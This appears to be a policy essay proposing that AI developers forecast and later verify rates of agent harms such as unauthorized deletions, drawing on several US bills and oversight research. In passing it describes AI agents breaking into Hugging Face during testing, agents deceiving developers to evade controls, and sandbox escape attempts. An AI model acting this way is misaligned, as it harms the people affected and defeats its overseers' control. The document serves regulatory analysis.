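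The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require each of the largest developers to hire a licensed verifier, which would report at least every six months on whether the developer had reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. Under the bill, the risk is acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh it, considering the "probability and magnitude" of each. Suppose a model's expected benefits are worth $20 billion and a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion. The benefits outweigh the risk only if the probability of the catastrophe is below 2%. A verifier that approves the model implicitly claims this, but the bill doesn't require anyone to state the probability.

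A new official in the Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for developers' risk procedures and could prescribe the format of their reports. The official might use these powers to require numerical estimates of catastrophic risk, but probably could not require them for everyday harms such as deleted files, because the procedures cover only catastrophic risks.

The bill would also bar states from imposing new duties on developers concerning outside audits, incident reporting or transparency about catastrophic risk, according to the sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). A state law requiring forecasts of deletions might survive, because deletions are not a catastrophic risk, but a developer could argue that the follow-up reports count as incident reporting. States could still regulate the companies that deploy AI.

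Senate negotiators were considering requiring developers to design models with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks, and letting the government block unsafe releases. Stan (2026), in *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports*, noted in September that nobody had published a text. Anthropic circulated its own draft bill, under which the government could ask a federal judge to block a model that could cause $1 billion in damage or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). This again sets a severity without a probability, so the judge would have to decide how likely such an outcome must be to justify blocking the model. The evidence would come from evaluators registered with the government.

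### Who has argued for numbers

*Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI*, a 2024 paper by Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, compares two ways to decide when a model is too dangerous. A *capability threshold* describes something the model must not be able to do without extra safeguards, such as guiding a novice through making a biological weapon. A *risk threshold* states how much harm is too much, for example by limiting how much a model may raise the probability of a given amount of damage. Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds more principled, because capabilities matter only insofar as they lead to harm, but harder to evaluate reliably. They recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions. Companies could use risk thresholds more directly if risk estimates improve.

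Their caution concerns rare, severe harms, for which estimates are weakest. It applies much less to unauthorized deletions, which developers can count. Their argument also supports requiring forecasts before setting limits, since a regulator with several years of forecasts and outcomes would know which rates developers can estimate well enough for a limit to be fair.

The physicist Max Tegmark told *The Guardian* that companies building superhuman AI must calculate the percentage chance that people lose control of it, and that feeling good about the risk is not enough. *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, which he published in 2025 with three MIT students, Engels, Baek and Kantamneni, proposes estimating this probability. They call it the Compton constant, after the physicist Arthur Compton, who is said to have estimated the chance that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere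 at slightly less than one in three million.

"Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight" measures how often a weaker AI succeeds in overseeing a stronger one in four games, including a debate and a search for hidden flaws in code. When the stronger AI was 400 points ahead on a rating scale like the one used in chess, the overseer succeeded between about 9% and 52% of the time, depending on the game. Nobody knows which game most resembles real oversight, so if a law required developers to state the probability that oversight would succeed before release, their estimates would rest largely on judgment. Those estimates would help reveal disagreements between developers, but customers could not use them for planning.

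AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point, because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. A duty to forecast fits this view fairly well, since developers could choose their own methods and the outcomes would show which ones worked. ARI objects that nobody routinely checks what developers say under SB 53, so enforcement depends on media reports, whistleblowers and the suspicions of California's attorney general. A forecast would be easier to enforce than a description of safety procedures, because the developer's own records would later show whether the forecast was right.

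### Harm before release

A duty to state a rate "before deployment" would not have applied to OpenAI's agents when they broke into Hugging Face during testing in July 2026. All three state laws and the FRONTIER Act define deploying a model as making it available to a third party, and they exclude access mainly for developing or evaluating it. An estimate, however accurate, therefore comes too late if the harm happens during testing.

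The incident also shows the limits of the reporting rules. In California, a developer must report a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury, and must report other harm if it is catastrophic. If a break-in injured nobody and did less than $1 billion in damage, the developer would therefore have to report it only if the agents had deceived the developer to get around its controls, in a way that showed a materially greater catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to elicit it is exempt. The FRONTIER Act drops the injury requirement for a loss of control, so it would probably cover a similar break-in. The EU code gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model, and applies throughout the model's development.

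A law could require a developer to state an estimated rate when it first gives a model access to the internet, working passwords or other people's data, whether for a customer, an employee or a test. The developer would have little evidence at that stage. If it had run the model 3,000 times in an isolated copy of the test and seen no attempt to break out, the rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000 by the rule of three. At that rate, a test with 1,000 agents might well include one attempt. The agents in the July break-in also communicated with one another, so one agent's discovery could have spread to the rest. The developer should state the upper bound and explain what would stop an agent that tried to get out, because isolation matters more than the forecast this early.

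California already requires large developers to send the state's emergency services office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months unless they specify another reasonable schedule. The office keeps these summaries confidential. A short amendment could require the summaries to include how many harmful actions agents took during testing and internal work, and how many hours the agents ran.

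### Choosing the terms

A legislature that requires forecasts at release has to decide what form the figure takes. If the developer gives a single number, readers can't tell whether a miss is a small error or a serious one. A broad band can hide a serious error altogether, as the European scale for drug side effects would by counting both 10 and 35 deletions per 100,000 tasks as "rare". A point estimate with a range avoids both problems, provided the developer states its confidence in the range.

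The developer is usually the right company to make the forecast, because it has the model before release and sees how many customers use it. But a deployer can change the rate by adding tools or removing safeguards. If a bank connects an agent to its payment system, the developer can't be expected to know how often the agent will pay the wrong person. The developer could forecast the rate for standard uses with the default safeguards, and a deployer that substantially changes either could measure its own rate. Small deployers would need help, since a shop that runs 500 tasks a year will see too few failures to calculate a rate.

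Developers should publish rates of ordinary failures by default and file confidentially any figures that would help attackers. Current laws already make a similar division. California lets developers redact published documents to protect trade secrets or public safety, but they must describe and justify what they removed and keep the full version for five years. The trade-secret exception would need to be narrowed, because otherwise a developer could redact the rate itself.

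Illinois has a sensible rule for choosing who checks the figures. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. The auditors would need different skills from those they need under the current law, because they would regrade samples of tasks as well as check whether a company followed its own procedures. A New York State Senate bill on outside verifiers would have the regulator update its rules as the science and the supply of verifiers change. Such updates would also suit a young field like forecasting.

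Finally, lawmakers have to decide whether a high rate should block a release. A binding limit protects people who never read forecasts, but a regulator that set one today would have little evidence for choosing 20 over 50. LegiList's *S 10456* (2026) describes a New York bill that would move toward limits by having a state office set minimum standards to prevent "unreasonable" catastrophic risk. For deletions, a legislature could begin with disclosure and let the regulator propose limits once it has compared enough forecasts with outcomes. The drawback is that, until then, a developer could legally sell a model with a very high rate as long as it disclosed that rate.

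### A forecast of 10 and a measured rate of 35

An invented provision shows how these choices would work together:

1. Before release, the developer files a point estimate in a public registry, with a range that it believes has a 90% chance of containing the actual rate over the first 90 days. It also files the definition of the harm, the unit, the safeguards in use and the grader's instructions.
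2. After 90 days, it measures the rate in a random sample of at least 100,000 real tasks, using the same grader. People read every flag.
3. If the 95% interval for the measured rate is entirely above the forecast range, and the measured rate is at least 50% above the top of the range, the developer must notify its customers within five working days and explain the error within 30.
4. A wrong forecast carries no penalty if the developer made it in good faith and followed the procedure. False statements, missing records and late notices lead to fines.

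Suppose a developer forecasts 10 unauthorized deletions per 100,000 coding tasks, with a range of 5 to 20. After 90 days, it finds 35 in a sample of 100,000 tasks. The 95% interval is about 24 to 49, entirely above the forecast range, and 35 is 75% above the top of that range, so the developer has to notify its customers. If the agent has handled two million tasks, it has probably made about 700 unauthorized deletions instead of the expected 200.

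Without the minimum sample size, a developer that feared bad news could avoid having to disclose it by taking a small sample. With seven deletions in 20,000 tasks, the measured rate would still be 35 per 100,000, but the interval would run from 14 to 72. That interval would overlap the forecast range, so the developer would not have to tell anyone. The regulator should raise the minimum if the tasks come from only a few customers, because they would then provide less independent evidence.

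The notice would change some customers' decisions. For example, a firm that runs 7,000 coding tasks a year and loses $20,000 per deletion would expect to lose $14,000 a year at the forecast rate and $28,000 at the top of the range, so a backup system that costs $30,000 a year wouldn't be worth buying. At 35 deletions per 100,000 tasks, the expected loss would be $49,000, and the backup would be worth the money.

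The developer then has to find out what went wrong. It replays a sample of the new tasks in the simulator it used for the forecast and gets a rate of 25. The simulator and the model haven't changed, so the rise from 10 to 25 must come mainly from customers giving the agent riskier work. The remaining difference, between 25 and 35, comes from the simulator's failure to reproduce real use. These two increases, by factors of 2.5 and 1.4, multiply to give the full error, a factor of 3.5. If the replay had given 10 again, the whole error would have come from the simulator.

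Under the fourth clause, the developer pays no fine for this error. Its wording resembles that of SB 53, which bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk but excuses those that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances. The same protection should cover forecasts that turn out too high, because otherwise developers will have a reason to underestimate.

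Fining every developer whose rate fell outside its range would be a mistake, because developers would respond with ranges of 1 to 1,000. But if wide ranges cost nothing, they may do that anyway. The regulator could publish an *interval score*, which penalizes both width and misses:

score = width of the range + (2/α) × distance by which the outcome missed it

Here α is the chance of a miss that the developer claimed. For a 90% range, α is 0.1, so the multiplier is 20. Lower scores are better. Because the errors are multiples, it makes sense to measure distance in doublings. The range of 5 to 20 is two doublings wide, and 35 is about 0.8 doublings above the top.

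| Range stated | Width in doublings | Penalty for missing 35 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 20 | 2 | 16.1 | 18.1 |
| 2.5 to 40 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 1 to 1,000 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

The developer would have scored best with a wider range that was still narrow enough to be useful. Like the logarithmic score, the interval score is proper, so the developer gains nothing by stating a range it doesn't believe.

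The cost would be modest for a large company. At the earlier illustrative price of $1 per simulated task, a forecast from 100,000 tasks costs $100,000. If the grader wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless tasks, people would have to read about 135 flags in the follow-up sample. The same tasks can be used to forecast several kinds of harm. A startup might still find this expensive, which is a good reason to keep a revenue threshold like the states' $500 million, at least at first. The requirement would also reduce privacy, because the developer and its auditors would have to examine customers' real work.

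### What the alternatives would catch

A legislature with limited time might prefer to strengthen the measures it already has. The table compares them with the invented provision.

| Measure | Deletions at 35 instead of 10 | A break-in during testing | Help with a biological weapon | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast with a 90-day check | Detects the rise and prompts a notice | Misses it unless the duty starts before testing | Too rare to forecast reliably | Simulation, grading and access to customers' tasks |
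| Incident reports | Misses it under current definitions | Depends on the definition | Reports it after the harm | Staff time to investigate and report |
| Outside audit of safety procedures | Misses it unless auditors sample tasks | May find poor isolation beforehand | May find that the developer skipped its own tests | Expert auditors with secure access |
| Capability threshold | Doesn't measure it | Identifies the ability to hack, but not the tendency | Can trigger safeguards before release | Specialized tests and possible delays |

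Incident reporting is inexpensive and reveals harms that nobody thought to forecast. But the 700 deletions in the example would cost customers about $14 million, at $20,000 each, and no single deletion would come close to meeting California's definition of a critical safety incident. Lowering the threshold to include them would produce hundreds of reports from one model, and the regulator would still need the number of tasks to calculate a rate. The rule would then amount to measuring the rate of harm after deployment, which is the second half of a duty to forecast.

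Capability thresholds work better for biological weapons, where one success could be a catastrophe and it makes no sense to wait 90 days to measure the rate. They don't help with deletions, because nearly every useful coding agent can delete a database. Audits work best alongside the other measures. An auditor can check whether a forecast was honest and can find problems that a rate might not reveal, such as a filter the developer turned off or a test network left connected to the internet.

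Customers could also rely on lawsuits or contracts instead of a new law. A large bank might persuade a developer to include forecast failure rates in its contract and pay compensation if the forecasts prove too low. Most customers have neither the bargaining power nor enough data to do this. The firm with 50,000 tasks a year would run about 12,300 in 90 days and suffer about four deletions at the rate of 35 per 100,000 tasks. But even if the true rate were 20, the top of the forecast range, the firm would have a 24% chance of four or more deletions. It could sue over the deletions, but it couldn't tell from its own records whether the forecast was wrong or it had been unlucky. The developer can tell because it has data from millions of tasks.

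OpenAI voluntarily published its forecasts for consumer chat and their errors, which is more than any of these laws would have required. But a developer that publishes by choice can stop after a bad result, and customers most need to see the measured rate when it is well above the forecast, such as 35 when the forecast was 10.
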